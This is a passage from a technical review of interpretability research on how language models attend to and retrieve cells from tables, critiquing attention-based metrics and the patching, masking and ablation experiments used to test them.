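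DiffuLLaMA can attend in both directions, but its AUROC varied as much as Qwen3-VL-8B's when the rows moved. Kwok and colleagues infer that a model has to be bidirectional throughout its training to be stable. That fits the data, but the inference depends on one case, because DiffuLLaMA is the only model in the comparison that was converted to bidirectional attention after its initial training. They also argue that bidirectional training explains both stability and overlap with human labels. DiffuLLaMA is a counterexample, since it has the highest overlap but is no more stable than Qwen3-VL-8B.

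Their explanation of one error has a similar problem. The question was "When does the tennis event end?", about a Summer Olympics schedule with columns for the event, its start and its end. The left-to-right model had an AUROC of 0, meaning that every irrelevant cell outranked every relevant one, and it answered 12:30. LLaDA had an AUROC of 1 and gave the correct time, 1:40. Kwok and colleagues say that the left-to-right model attended to the start times because they came first, and never reached the end time in the tennis row. But left-to-right attention did not force this error, because the last token of the prompt comes after the whole table and can attend to every cell. The end time also comes after both "Tennis" and the header "End", so its vector could already have included information from both.

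Kwok and colleagues also found that LLaDA's lead was largest where fewer than 10% of cells were relevant, and smaller where more than 40% were. They suggest that bidirectional attention helps most when an answer depends on a few cells. Table size could also explain this result, because a table has to be fairly large for only a few per cent of its cells to be relevant.

A separate comparison on 20 questions doesn't fit their suggestion well. LLaDA did best on questions with several steps, such as comparisons and ratios, and Qwen3-VL-8B nearly matched it on simple lookups. Lookups such as question A, "How many silver medals did Japan win?", have very few relevant cells, so their suggestion implies that LLaDA should have a large lead on them. LLaDA's average AUROC was 0.813, against 0.769 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and it scored higher on 13 of the 20 questions. If the two models were equally good, a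 split at least that uneven would occur about 26% of the time.

### Tables as pictures

In the TABQAWORLD study, Kwok and colleagues compared how accurately Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about tables presented as text, as pictures, or as pictures with the headers also in text. The model worked through each question over several turns, changing the table as it went. The results table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly. MMTU is a newer collection of varied table tasks.

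| Format | WikiTableQuestions | MMQA | MMTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON text | 72.2 | 59.4 | 30.3 |
| Markdown text | 71.2 | 58.4 | 36.4 |
| Picture | 81.8 | 61.4 | 37.4 |
| Picture and text headers | 78.8 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The gain from pictures is clear only on WikiTableQuestions, although the researchers describe it as consistent. Their error figures match samples of about 200 questions per dataset. At that sample size, the picture's 10.6-point lead over Markdown on WikiTableQuestions is about 2.5 standard errors, while its leads of 3.0 points on MMQA and 1.0 on MMTU are each less than one.

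They attribute the gain partly to attention, based on the question about plants in Algeria, where the model's attention was more scattered with text than with the picture. One question can't establish a general pattern. The accuracy gain may also come from the model needing fewer turns with pictures, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. It averaged 5.6 turns per WikiTableQuestions question with pictures and 9.0 with Markdown.

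The TABALIGN study by Kwok and colleagues uses the same question to compare Qwen3-VL-8B with LLaDA, with both models reading the table as text. Qwen3-VL-8B again spreads its attention over irrelevant rows. TABALIGN attributes this to left-to-right attention, while the other study attributes it to the text format. Testing both models on text and images would separate the two explanations, but LLaDA can't take images as input. Comparing several left-to-right models on both formats, over many questions, would at least test the text-format explanation.

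The two studies are harder to reconcile on attention to the picture. TABQAWORLD maps where Qwen3-VL-8B attends in a picture of a table, while in TABALIGN the model's last prompt token gives the picture an attention weight of exactly zero. The zeros also appeared in a larger sample of 180 questions, whose prompts each contained between 392 and 1,292 picture tokens.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the question tokens, which come after the picture, gather information from it. The last token could then get this information from the question tokens without attending to the picture directly. This would explain how the model answers correctly from pictures, and a map of attention from the question tokens could look like the one in TABQAWORLD. They also mention a second route through the component that converts the picture into vectors, but that component places its output at the picture's positions,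 so attention still has to carry the information to the answer.

Neither route explains why the weights are exactly zero. A simple test for a masking error is to have the copy of the model that supplied the weights answer the questions from the pictures alone. If it scored no better than it does without a picture, the software probably hid the picture from the model, which would make the zeros an error. If it answered as well as Qwen3-VL-8B normally does with pictures, other tokens must have attended to the picture, and their weights would show where.

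## Why attention to a cell does not show reliance on it

Even if a model's attention matched the relevant cells perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 on every question, the model could still have recalled its answers from training. Attention weights come from a single run, so they don't show how the answer would change if someone edited a cell. Researchers argued in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output, and that dispute still shapes how people interpret attention to tables.

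### The dispute of 2019

The models in the dispute were far simpler than current ones. Most were recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, so the vector at each word also reflected the words around it. An attention layer then gave each word a weight and added up the weighted vectors, and a classifier used the sum to predict, for example, whether a film review was positive. Highlighting the words with the largest weights therefore may not show which words the prediction relied on.

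Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words a model relies on. They first compared each word's attention weight with how much deleting the word changed the model's output, which is close to a test of reliance. They compared the two rankings of words using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, tau averaged about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the two rankings therefore put 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On questions about CNN news articles, tau averaged 0.16.

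They then kept the rest of the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received much of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet both produced the same confident negative prediction.

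The exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where moving the model's attention away from the original words did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes were strong evidence by themselves. A table lookup is more like this case than like a film review. The answer to question A, "How many silver medals did Japan win?", is in just one cell.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights from models that sorted documents into five or ten classes. When they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, the predicted class usually didn't change. Even so, removing the largest weight nearly always shifted the output more than removing a random one, so the weights did carry some information.

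They also removed weights one at a time, largest first, until the predicted class changed. For comparison, they repeated the test with the weights ranked by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. In every model whose vectors mixed information between words, following the gradient ranking changed the class with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as following the attention ranking did. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

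Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace. They objected that a trained model computes its weights from the text, so weights that a researcher finds separately for each text don't belong to any real model. They also argued that an explanation can be valid even if another one exists. They supported the reply with four tests on classification tasks:

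- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to weight all words equally. On one news dataset, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention. If a task barely needs attention, it can't show whether attention explains anything.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points. On some data the weights varied a lot between runs, which makes the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace less surprising.
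- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while using different weights. It succeeded, although its weights couldn't move as far as those found one text at a time.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the weights from each model to a simpler network that processes every word in isolation.

The table shows the F1 scores from the last test.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
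|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights were more useful than the adversary's on three of the four tasks. Trained weights are therefore not arbitrary and help identify words that matter for the task. But the test doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, because it measures how well a different network can use the weights.

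Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted two of the findings they examined. Their own adversary confirmed that different weights can produce the same predictions, and they found the evidence of a weak correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting words convincing. A large weight on a word therefore does not, by itself, show that the prediction depended on it, but the broader claim that attention explains nothing does not hold up.

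Their reply also separates plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models and says measuring faithfulness is an open problem. Comparing attention with human labels, as Kwok and colleagues did in the TABALIGN study, measures plausibility.

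### Tests since 2019

The results on classification may not carry over fully to question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention weights for either task. Alternative weights may be rarer when the answer is in one place, although the failure of one training method doesn't rule them out.

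Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a fixed bonus to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark in every head of small language models. Measured attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, gains over short distances and losses over longer ones roughly cancelled out.

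This is limited evidence that more attention doesn't automatically mean more use. The largest bonus was 2, which multiplies a token's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to tokens without a bonus. A rise of only 16–24% suggests that the favoured tokens already held most of the attention, or that the average included other tokens. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, and acknowledge that the bonus may have had less effect further away.

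Their second argument doesn't match their figures. They measured how much average attention falls between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, and how often a model ranked the correct name above three distracting names at a distance of 80 tokens.

| Model | Fall in attention | Correct name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

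Of the three models, the one that lost the least attention retrieved best, and the one that lost the most retrieved worst. The paper nevertheless concludes that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval, and it describes the gap between the Llama model and OPT as running in the opposite direction. Three models that differ in many other ways can't establish a connection between attention loss and retrieval, but these results don't count against one either.

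*ICE* (2026) tests explanations by intervening on the input, for example by deleting words. It scores the faithfulness of attention as a win rate and treats anything below 50% as misleading. The rate ranged from 44.0% to 86.4% across three small models and four datasets, so a result for one model and task is weak evidence about another. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, how well an explanation matched human judgement was uncorrelated with how faithful it was (the correlation was below 0.04 in magnitude for all three models tested). If the same holds for tables, a high AUROC against human labels would not be evidence of reliance.

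The same study also weakens part of the 2019 case. Most of the misleading explanations it found came from gradients, which both Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith had compared with attention. Disagreement between attention and gradients may therefore come from errors in the gradients. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons with deletion.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition that would settle such cases. An explanation is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes, and if the model's training prepared it for that kind of intervention. Changing Japan's 10 to 14 meets the second condition, because the edited table looks like any other table. Shuffling the attention weights inside a trained model probably doesn't, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Cell attention would be faithful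 in this sense only if editing cells with more attention changed the answer more.

### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight can fail to predict the effect of editing a cell because the cell's contribution to the head's output also depends on the length of the transformed vector that the weight multiplies. Suppose one head gives the "Japan" cell a weight of 0.6 and the "10" cell a weight of 0.1. If the transformed vector has a length of 0.1 at "Japan" and 2 at "10", the sizes of their contributions are 0.06 and 0.20. The "10" cell contributes more than three times as much as the "Japan" cell with one sixth of the attention.

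*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Wang and colleagues extended this to whole segments of a prompt. In layer $l$, the value-weighted contribution of segment $S$ is

$$C^{l}(S)=\frac{1}{|G|\,N}\sum_{i\in G}\left\lVert\,\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\alpha^{l,h}_{i,j}\,x_j W^{l,h}_{OV}\right\rVert_2$$

As before, $G$ is the set of positions whose attention the researcher measures, and $N$ is the number of heads. Double bars denote the length of a vector. If $S$ contains only the tokens of one cell, the formula gives a score for that cell.

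The formula adds the vectors before taking the length, so contributions in opposite directions cancel. If the vectors from the 7 and the 10 in Japan's row each have length 0.20 and point in opposite directions, their joint contribution is zero. Unlike attention shares, the scores of individual cells therefore don't add up to the score for the table.

When Wang and colleagues applied the measure, the system prompt contributed little in any layer, although it received more attention than the table in most layers. The table's contribution grew in the later layers and peaked near the end. The comparison between segments in the same layer is more reliable than the comparison across layers. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer, so a larger contribution near the end may not be larger relative to the vector it is added to.

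The system prompt is an example of an attention sink. Softmax forces the attention weights each token assigns to sum to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to gather. The head can leave the residual stream almost unchanged by giving most of the weight to a position with a tiny transformed vector. Sinks usually form at the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Dangal and Shakya found one by accident. In their Llama model, average attention fell steadily with distance, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens to 3.7 times its level at five tokens. At 100 tokens, their sample included the first token of the text.

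A sink can distort a cell score if the prompt starts with the table. The first header, "Nation", might then receive a lot of attention because of its position. For question B, "Which nation won the most gold medals?", the widest labelling rule counts that header as relevant, so the sink would raise the overlap score without contributing to the answer. Putting a sentence of instructions before the table reduces this risk.

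Sinks also complicate comparisons between models. Wang and colleagues report that models with extra training on tables, such as TableGPT2, give the table more attention and have weaker sinks. Since attention shares must sum to 1, some of the increase may be weight that would otherwise have gone to the sink.

A value-weighted score still does not measure reliance. A head might pass on a vector with a large norm that encodes only that the 10 is a number in the third column. Changing the 10 to 14 would then leave that vector almost the same.

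### Content that moves between positions

The vector at a cell starts out representing that cell's own text, but each layer adds information from earlier tokens. A model could answer question A like this:

1. In layer 5, the vertical bar after Japan's 10 attends to the 10 and copies its content.
2. In layer 14, the last token of the prompt gives the bar a weight of 0.50 and the 10 a weight of 0.01.
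3. The model answers 10, using the copy at the bar.

A researcher who scored attention in layer 14 would conclude that the model had hardly used the cell. But changing the 10 to 14 would also change the copy at the bar, so the model would answer 14. If the copy were in the next cell, "Uzbekistan", the model would appear to have read the wrong row. Because attention runs left to right, information from the 10 could reach Uzbekistan's row or the question after the table, but not China's row, which comes earlier.

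The experiments from 2019 support this explanation for recurrent networks. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that kept each word's vector separate, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith compared recurrent networks with ones that mixed only neighbouring words or none at all. With less mixing, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals, which suggests the recurrent networks had spread the evidence over many positions.

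Language models probably have the same problem, because they have dozens of layers that can mix content, but these experiments didn't test language models. Zhang and colleagues' swaps at bars and line breaks suggest that these delimiters can carry information about a cell's position, but didn't test whether they also carry its value.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that punctuation matters because of the information stored in its vectors. Their evidence is that adding commas to a text did less harm than adding random words. In GPT-2, at 80 tokens, commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007 and random words by 0.029. This evidence is weak because a random word can also change the meaning of a sentence. Swapping the vectors at the commas between two runs would test the idea directly.

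### One head among a thousand

Averaging can also hide a single head that carries a cell's content to the answer, as in the earlier example of one head with a weight of 0.80. Intervening on many heads at once can hide the effect of a single head too. Dangal and Shakya gave their bonus to every head in every layer, so an improvement from one head could have cancelled out the damage from another. Their result is about average attention, and they recommend studying individual heads instead. Even a head with a weight of 0.80 on the right cell may not be necessary, because other heads may carry the same content. To find out, researchers have to switch the head off or replace its output.

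### Answers that come from written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can take its answer from its own text instead of the table. For question A, it might write "Japan's row lists 10 silver medals" and then copy the 10 from that sentence. The answer still relies on the cell, because if the cell had held 14, the model would have written 14 in the sentence.

Two edits can show where the model gets its final answer:

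| Table | Sentence already written | Answer if the model copies the sentence | Answer if it returns to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's silver is 14 | "10 silver medals" | 10 | 14 |
| Japan's silver is 10 | "12 silver medals" | 12 | 10 |

In both cases the researcher supplies the table and the sentence, and the model writes only the answer. To test whether the whole process relies on the cell, the researcher has to let the model write its reasoning again after the edit. A researcher who kept the old sentence and saw the answer stay at 10 could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the table from the start.

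When Wang and colleagues measured attention from the final answer tokens alone, written reasoning increased attention to the table only in the first few layers. The increase was 1.85% in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, and 13.56%, 9.12%, 1.52% and 7.45% in layers 1 to 4 of Qwen2.5-7B.

They take the increase in the first layers as a sign that reasoning ties the answer more closely to the table. But attention in those layers is spread over the whole table, so the increase doesn't show that the relevant cells received more attention. They attribute the small decrease in later layers to the model reading its own reasoning, but they didn't test this.

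Models trained on table questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, showed the largest increase in attention to the table when they reasoned, averaged over everything they wrote. One of these models, Table-R1-7B, also improved from 69.75% to 82.30% accuracy when it reasoned in writing. Better use of the table may explain both results, but written reasoning usually repeats the table's values, and a model is likely to attend to a cell while copying it. The extra attention therefore doesn't show which of the copied values the answer depended on.

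### What attention is still useful for

Misplaced attention can still be a useful warning sign, because it only has to be associated with errors, not cause them. If models are more often wrong when their attention misses the correct cell, as Wang and colleagues' figures suggest, a person could check those answers first. Attention to the correct cell is a less reliable sign that an answer is right, because a model can attend to the 10 without using it.

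Attention can also help choose which cells to edit. Testing each of the 48 cells in the full medal table takes 48 extra runs per question, while testing the ten most attended takes ten. The edits then show whether the model relies on each tested cell. Testing a random sample of the other cells is also worthwhile, since copied content and written reasoning can both leave an important cell with little attention.

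Kwok and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for TABALIGN. They call cell attention a "labelable proxy" for whether a step uses the intended evidence, and say it is not a complete causal explanation. With the planner and the answering model held fixed, feedback based on attention gave an average accuracy of 81.9% over six datasets, compared with 77.1% for the best feedback based on text overlap. The gain shows that attention can be a useful signal, but not that the model relied on the cells it attended to.

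Attention to the relevant cells could become a less informative proxy for reliance on them if developers trained a model to raise its attention score. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model to attend differently from the original model while making nearly the same predictions. A language model might likewise learn to attend to the relevant cells without using them any more than before.

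## Intervening inside the model

Changing Japan's value of 10 in the table can show that a model relies on that cell, but not how the cell's content reaches the answer. Attention weights suggest a route, but they don't show that the answer depends on it. With an open model, researchers can test the route by changing attention weights or internal states during a run and checking whether the answer changes.

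### Four methods

Attention masking stops chosen positions from attending to others. To hide the 10 from the last token of the prompt, the researcher sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before softmax. The weight on the 10 becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. Setting the weight to zero after softmax also works, but the remaining weights then sum to less than 1. If the answer gets worse, it probably depended on information passed through the blocked connection.

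Head ablation removes everything a head contributes, whatever it attends to. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts, which disturbs later layers less. *TinySQL* (2025), a study of models that turn questions into SQL queries, tried both on whole layers, and performance fell either way.

Some attention heads matter for almost every task, so a drop in accuracy after ablating a head doesn't show that the head is specific to the task being tested. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports the drop in general performance. On one task, removing a single head from Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy from 100% to 18.2%, while general performance fell by only 0.2 points.

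Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in one respect and has a different answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the state at one position and layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards the clean one.

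If copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted run brings back the clean answer, that state was enough to restore it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patches in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the clean answer depends on the original state.

A linear probe reads a model's internal states without changing them. It uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a state vector to predict something, such as a cell's column number. Its score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A probe needs a baseline, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares its probes with ones trained on shuffled and random targets. Even with a baseline, a high score shows only that the state encodes the information, not that the model uses it.

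### A patch worked through

Take question A, "How many silver medals did Japan win?", with the original table as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has 14 in Japan's silver cell. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is the logit of 10 minus the logit of 14. The normalised patching effect is

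$$\text{Effect}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean difference. Suppose the difference is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and the researcher copies one state at a time (all figures are invented):

| State copied into the corrupted run | LD after the patch | Effect |
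|---|---|---|
| Japan's silver cell, layer 3 | 5.5 | 0.95 |
| Japan's silver cell, layer 14 | −3.0 | 0.10 |
| The bar after that cell, layer 14 | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| China's silver cell, layer 14 | −4.0 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the effect is (5.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.95. The answer depends on the cell, but by layer 14 most of the cell's content has moved to the vertical bar. *Where's the Plan?* found a similar shift when Gemma-3-27B wrote rhyming couplets. Around layer 30, the position that controlled the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed at the last word.

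The effect measures logits, so a patch can have an effect without changing the model's answer. In this example, the logits for 10 and 14 are equal at an effect of 0.40, so a patch with an effect of 0.30 would leave the answer at 14. The measure also ignores every other possible answer. Qwen models tokenize numbers digit by digit, so 10 and 14 share their first token, and the researcher would have to compare the second digit or use a value such as 24.

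The corrupted prompt determines what a patch can detect. If the researcher changes "silver" to "gold" in the question and leaves the table alone, patching shows how the model selects a column. It can't show where the model stores the value 10, because the 10 is in the table in both runs.

A patch near the end of the model often works simply because it copies the finished answer, which the state at the last token may already contain by then. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) raises this possibility about one of its own results. A failed patch is also hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied states from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. On average, only 17% of the states restored the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The other states may have lacked the necessary information,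 or the second run may not have been able to use it.

### Hiding the whole table

Wang and colleagues tested whether models depend on attention to tables by masking it. They divided each model's layers into four equal blocks and set all attention to table tokens to zero in one block at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the blocks are layers 1–8, 9–16, 17–24 and 25–32. They tested five models on three datasets, with tables in both Markdown and HTML.

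Masking either of the first two blocks lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. Masking the last block had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or on two table-trained models of the same family. One of these, TAMA, lost 58.8 points with the first block masked, 56.3 with the second and only 6.5 with the last. Qwen2.5-7B and its table-trained relative Table-R1-7B lost a lot of accuracy whichever block was masked.

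The results for the last block show that a large contribution may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues had found that the table's value-weighted contribution peaks near the final layers, and one cluster of Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads is in layers 26–28. Yet Llama-family models hardly needed the table there, probably because they had already copied the necessary information from it to other positions.

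The effects of blocking attention in the early layers are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that models need to scan the table broadly at first. But if the mask also applied to attention between table tokens, information from "Japan" and "Silver" could not reach the 10 in those layers. The model might then fail because the cell's vector didn't encode whose medals the 10 counted, even if later layers could attend to the cell. Blocking only the question and answer tokens from attending to the table would separate the two explanations.

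The mask may also have disrupted the models more generally. TAMA's normal accuracy with Markdown tables averages between 63% and 74%, depending on which three of the study's four datasets are included. A fall of 58.8 points would leave it between about 5% and 15%. The three datasets used for masking aren't named, but if TabFact was one of them, guessing "entailed" or "refuted" at random would get about half its questions right and keep the average near 17%, even with no correct answers on the other two. TAMA would then have done worse than a model that couldn't see the table but still gave valid answers.

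Even without this problem, the experiment could show only that the models need the table, because it hides the relevant cells along with the irrelevant cells, the headers and the delimiters. With the table hidden, a model that answers question A from the wrong row would fail just as badly as one that reads Japan's 10.

### Hiding only the relevant cells

A sharper test masks "Japan" and the 10, then masks equally many irrelevant cells in the same layers and compares the damage. "China" and the 9 are a natural control because they are also a name and a silver medal count. A third mask can hide everything except the relevant cells. Three kinds of model would respond differently:

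| Cells hidden | Model that reads the relevant cells | Model that recalls the answer | Model that breaks under any mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Japan" and 10 | wrong or no answer | 10 | wrong or no answer |
| "China" and 9 | 10 | 10 | wrong or no answer |
| All except "Japan", "Silver" and 10 | 10 | 10 | wrong or no answer |

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared hiding the relevant cells with hiding control cells. If a model answered 80% of lookup questions correctly with no cells hidden, 76% with the control cells hidden and 25% with the relevant cells hidden, about 51 of the 55 points lost in the last case would come from hiding the relevant cells in particular.

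The control cells should match the relevant ones in number, token length, and the attention they receive. A name with four tokens is a poor control for a name with one, and hiding cells that receive 17% of a head's attention disturbs the head more than hiding cells that receive 4%. In a table of nine cells, it may be impossible to match both length and attention. Larger tables offer more choice, and testing many irrelevant pairs shows how much the damage varies from pair to pair.

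The researcher also has to decide which tokens lose access. Hiding the 10 from every other position in every layer has almost the same effect as deleting the cell, except that later tokens keep their positions. Selective masking is more informative. If hiding the 10 from only the last prompt token doesn't hurt performance, but hiding it from the whole prompt does, the content travels through other positions. Repeating the test layer by layer shows where this happens.

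### How a model finds one cell

Zhang and colleagues studied how models look up a cell, using three of the four methods (all but attention masking). They generated 500 tables with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns. Each question named one row and one column exactly as they appeared in the table, and the prompt began with a worked example. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, but they repeated the main analyses on four other models.

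They describe three stages, in which the model first matches the words in the question to the table's headers, then locates the cell, and finally passes the cell's content to the end of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Matching headers | Locating the cell | Passing on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.8 | layers 1–12 | 13–18 | 19–28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0 | 1–16 | 17–23 | 24–36 |
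| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.0 | 1–26 | 27–46 | 47–64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8 | 1–11 | 12–14 | 15–28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 1–12 | 13–15 | 16–32 |

The evidence for these stages comes mainly from patching between runs that differed only in the question. In Qwen3-4B, patching had the largest effects at the question's row and column words in the early layers and at the target cell in the middle layers. After layer 23, patching any part of the input made little difference. According to the published description, corrupted states were patched into the clean run, but the formula above would then give a harmless patch a score of 1. Since the researchers treat scores near 0 as negligible and 1 as full recovery, they probably patched clean states into the corrupted run.

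In the Llama models, patching the table tokens had almost no effect in any layer. Zhang and colleagues infer that the last token retrieves the answer directly from the table instead of using information computed at the table tokens. The table was the same in both runs, so the patches could only detect differences caused by the question, and the result doesn't mean that Llama ignores the cells.

A more serious problem is that two of the results require different prompt orders, unless the researchers measured attention in the opposite direction from the one they describe. The effect at the target cell fits only a prompt with the question first. But the evidence for the first stage includes heads that attend from the question's words to the table's headers, which is possible only if the table comes first. If the table did come first, any left-to-right model would show near-zero effects, as the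 Llama models did.

Other evidence for header matching is weaker than it looks. In the early layers, the vector for a name in the question was nearly always more similar to the correct header's vector than to any other header's, but the two start out almost the same because the question repeats the header word for word.

### Removing the heads that match headers

The ablations test more directly whether attention to a header matters. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how much more it attended from the row name in the question to the correct row header than to the other row headers on average. They called the 20 highest-scoring heads row-alignment heads, and 95% of them were in layers 1–16. They chose 20 column-alignment heads the same way, then set each group's output to zero.

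| Heads removed from Qwen3-4B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4 |
| 20 row-alignment heads | 5.2 |
| 20 column-alignment heads | 87.8 |
| 20 random heads | 80.6 |

Removing the row-alignment heads nearly eliminated correct answers, while removing the column-alignment heads did less harm than removing random heads. The model therefore didn't depend on its strongest attention to column headers to find the column. Both groups attended to the right headers, so a researcher could not have determined from their attention alone which group the model needed.

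The result for rows doesn't show that these heads only match row names. If they did only that, removing them should mostly produce answers from the right column but the wrong row. Such errors made up 29.4% of answers after removing these heads, compared with 11.0% after removing random heads. Zhang and colleagues take the increase as confirmation, but total errors also rose. If both figures are shares of all questions, wrong-row answers were 31% of the errors after removing row-alignment heads and 57% after removing random heads. Most of the other errors therefore suggest that removing the row-alignment heads disrupts more than the model's ability to find the right row.

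This may be partly because early heads matter for many tasks. The researchers don't say whether the random heads came from the same layers. A fairer control would take random heads from layers 1–16, repeat the draw several times, and also measure how much performance drops on ordinary text tasks, as *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* does with general performance.

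For the final stage, Zhang and colleagues patched individual heads at the last token of the prompt. Heads with positive effects became common from layer 24 onwards, and three of them also gave the target cell significant attention in more than 70% of the samples. This is better evidence than attention alone, because the same heads attend to the cell and help move the answer towards it. Still, the plotted effects of single heads reach only about 0.10 in Qwen3-4B and about 0.006 in Qwen2.5-32B, so no single head determines the answer. Removing the three heads together would show whether the model depends on them, but the researchers didn't report that test.

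### Counting bars

Since the column-alignment heads weren't necessary, the model must have another way to find the column. Zhang and colleagues propose that it counts the delimiters. In their clearest test, they inserted either extra vertical bars or random characters with the same number of tokens into the target row. Without an insertion, Qwen3-4B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly.

| Inserted text | Accuracy, inserted before the target column (%) | Accuracy, inserted after it (%) |
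|---|---|---|
| Extra bars | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Random characters | 66.5 | 68.0 |

Distance in tokens can't explain the difference, because the random characters were equally long. Zhang and colleagues call the fall to 26.2% a catastrophic failure, but it may show the model reading the damaged table correctly. Suppose someone adds a bar to Japan's row:

```
| Nation | Gold | Silver |
| Japan | | 7 | 10 |
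```

The third entry is now 7, so a model that counts bars should give 7 as the number of silver medals, which the test scores as wrong. If most of the new errors were values from one column to the left, that would be very strong evidence that the model counts bars, but the paper doesn't break down the errors.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the model works out positions at the delimiters first and then passes them to the cells, and linear probes support this to some extent. Probes at the bars between cells predicted the column number with an $R^2$ above 0.95 in the early layers, while probes at the cells became accurate only at about layer 15. The same delay appeared with CSV and HTML tables. However, bars may be easier to probe because every bar is the same token and every cell has different content. Stronger evidence comes from swapping the outputs of heads linked to the delimiters, which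 almost completely switched the answer for columns.

The best $R^2$ at the cells was 0.954 for columns and 0.809 for rows, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models navigate mainly by column. The way they measured position could explain much of the gap. According to the appendix, they scaled row numbers so that the last row always counted as 1. When a left-to-right model reaches the fourth row, it has no information about whether the table has 4 rows or 20. If every length from 4 to 20 were equally likely, even a perfect row counter would reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.75. Column numbers don't have this problem in the rows below the header, because the header shows how many columns there are.

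The published 0.809 is above that limit. Perhaps the researchers used unscaled row numbers, as the main text suggests. The probe may instead have learned to recognise individual tables, since the data was split at random and cells from one table could end up in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids the second problem by keeping all the states from one question in the same set.

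### Pushing the model to another column

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change which column a model selected. They calculated the average difference between the states at neighbouring column headers, then added multiples of this difference to the state at the target header in layers 17–23. In all five models, this moved the answer towards other columns, with peak effects between 0.62 and 0.89. The states at the headers therefore influence which column a model reads.

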